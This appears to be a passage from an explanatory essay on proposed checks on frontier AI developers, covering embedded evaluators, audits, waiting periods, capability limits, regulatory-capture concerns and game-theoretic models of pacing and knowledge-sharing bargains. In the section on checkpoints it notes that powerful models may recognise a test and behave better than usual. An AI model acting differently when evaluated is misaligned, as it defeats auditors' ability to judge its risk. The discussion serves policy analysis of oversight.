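The strongest check would give an outside body a veto. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that models above a certain level of computing power must be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do so. The government could block a model's release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

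Blocking a release wouldn't necessarily stop training. A developer could keep the model for internal use, which is what rivals most need to know about. Amodei's September essay went further and, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, described a possible system of checkpoints. Under this system, a model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be used.

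If auditors published their decisions, a rival would know at each checkpoint whether its competitor could legally continue. A favourable decision could still mislead the rival, because powerful models may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and thezvi worries that auditors would lack the power to act on what they found.

### What exists and what developers have proposed

Most of these checks were still proposals in early December 2026:

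| Check | In place | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR employees at Anthropic | OpenAI promised similar access; Amodei wants a law requiring it |
| Reports | Voluntary risk reports and some state transparency laws | Federal reporting rules with independent audits |
| Waiting periods | 14 days at Anthropic, by its own rule | 60 to 90 days for all leading developers, by law |
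| Perplexity limits | OpenAI has published its own scores | A common limit, with no agreed figure |
| Audits with blocking power | No American federal law requires them | Amodei's proposals for testing and checkpoints |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that in mid-October OpenAI had promised evaluators but did not yet have them in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, but it is voluntary. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. CNA reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

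Amodei and OpenAI want different kinds of rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of development. His waiting period would limit speed, while Pachocki's limit would apply to the level developers reach. Pachocki's limit is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the frontier doesn't advance until safety catches up.

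A law would reassure rivals more than a voluntary limit, since it would also bind a developer that would never stop voluntarily. A voluntary limit could start sooner, but any developer could abandon it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), OpenAI's proposal also lacked a defined safety milestone and a way to measure it. The two approaches could be combined if developers agreed on a measure and Congress made the limit compulsory. Neither approach would bind China, and Amodei acknowledges that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement.

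### Would checks give away secrets?

To protect its secrets, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR by default, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Details of computing power and training are also sensitive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives evaluators deep access so they can publish reasoned conclusions without revealing the underlying secrets.

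An outside evaluator's conclusions should be enough to confirm a pause, but rivals have to trust an evaluator that the pausing developer chose. Letting rivals help choose the evaluator would be an improvement.

Capabilities are harder to publish safely. OpenAI's perplexity scores showed a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement in its next, unreleased model. A competitor could see these scores as an honest contribution to a joint limit, or as a reason to hurry.

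### Would rules protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office," according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that it would let established companies write the rules and keep others out, because only they can afford large legal teams. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

Compliance costs could favour large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei's testing rules would exempt models below a computing threshold, which would protect small companies until they try to build frontier models.

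A shared limit on capability has the opposite effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so the leader loses its lead. Amodei also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one weak national rule that replaced state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

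Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Washington had already punished Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, so a developer has reason to fear that a government with blocking power would use it against companies it disliked. Amodei's June proposal calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection would matter as much to rivals as to Anthropic, because rivals would learn nothing about safety from a politically motivated ban.

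### Would a visible pause invite others to wait?

In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can make each firm more inclined to wait for the other to stop, but being able to restart reduces what a firm loses by stopping first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's new examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed down. This failed attempt earns the leader only 1.5% less than racing throughout, though the leader still prefers to race if it knows what its rival will do.

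A follower that keeps racing is harder to interpret. In the pacing equilibrium, even a follower that is willing to stop races until it catches up, so until then it looks the same as one that would never stop. Inspectors could confirm that it was racing, but not whether it would stop later. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on the level at which each would stop, then checking whether the follower stopped there.

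### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could instead offer a follower benefits for staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, bases this idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not seeking weapons.

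In the model, two countries can research AI, and research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The first to make a transformative breakthrough wins a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery short of the breakthrough, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If either country breaks the bargain, both may start racing.

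Paying the laggard to stop racing wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. A laggard could take a single large payment and resume racing, while a leader could stop making regular payments once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes survive even when the countries can't monitor each other perfectly.

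Whether each country accepts the bargain can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example with high stakes, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share. When ordinary AI advances are worth less, the bargain works with any sufficiently large lead, because a laggard that far behind has little reason to race.

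Stafford and Trager don't explain how to measure a discovery, so we can't tell how many months' lead would suit a real bargain. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and the American companies are closer still to one another. Stafford and Trager's example suggests that very close American rivals might find a bargain harder to reach than Washington and Beijing would. But a laggard that feared domination might refuse to let the leader win on any terms, and Amodei wants to keep restricting chip sales to China. Sharing tested safety methods would be easier for a leader to accept, but it might not be enough to persuade a laggard to stop.
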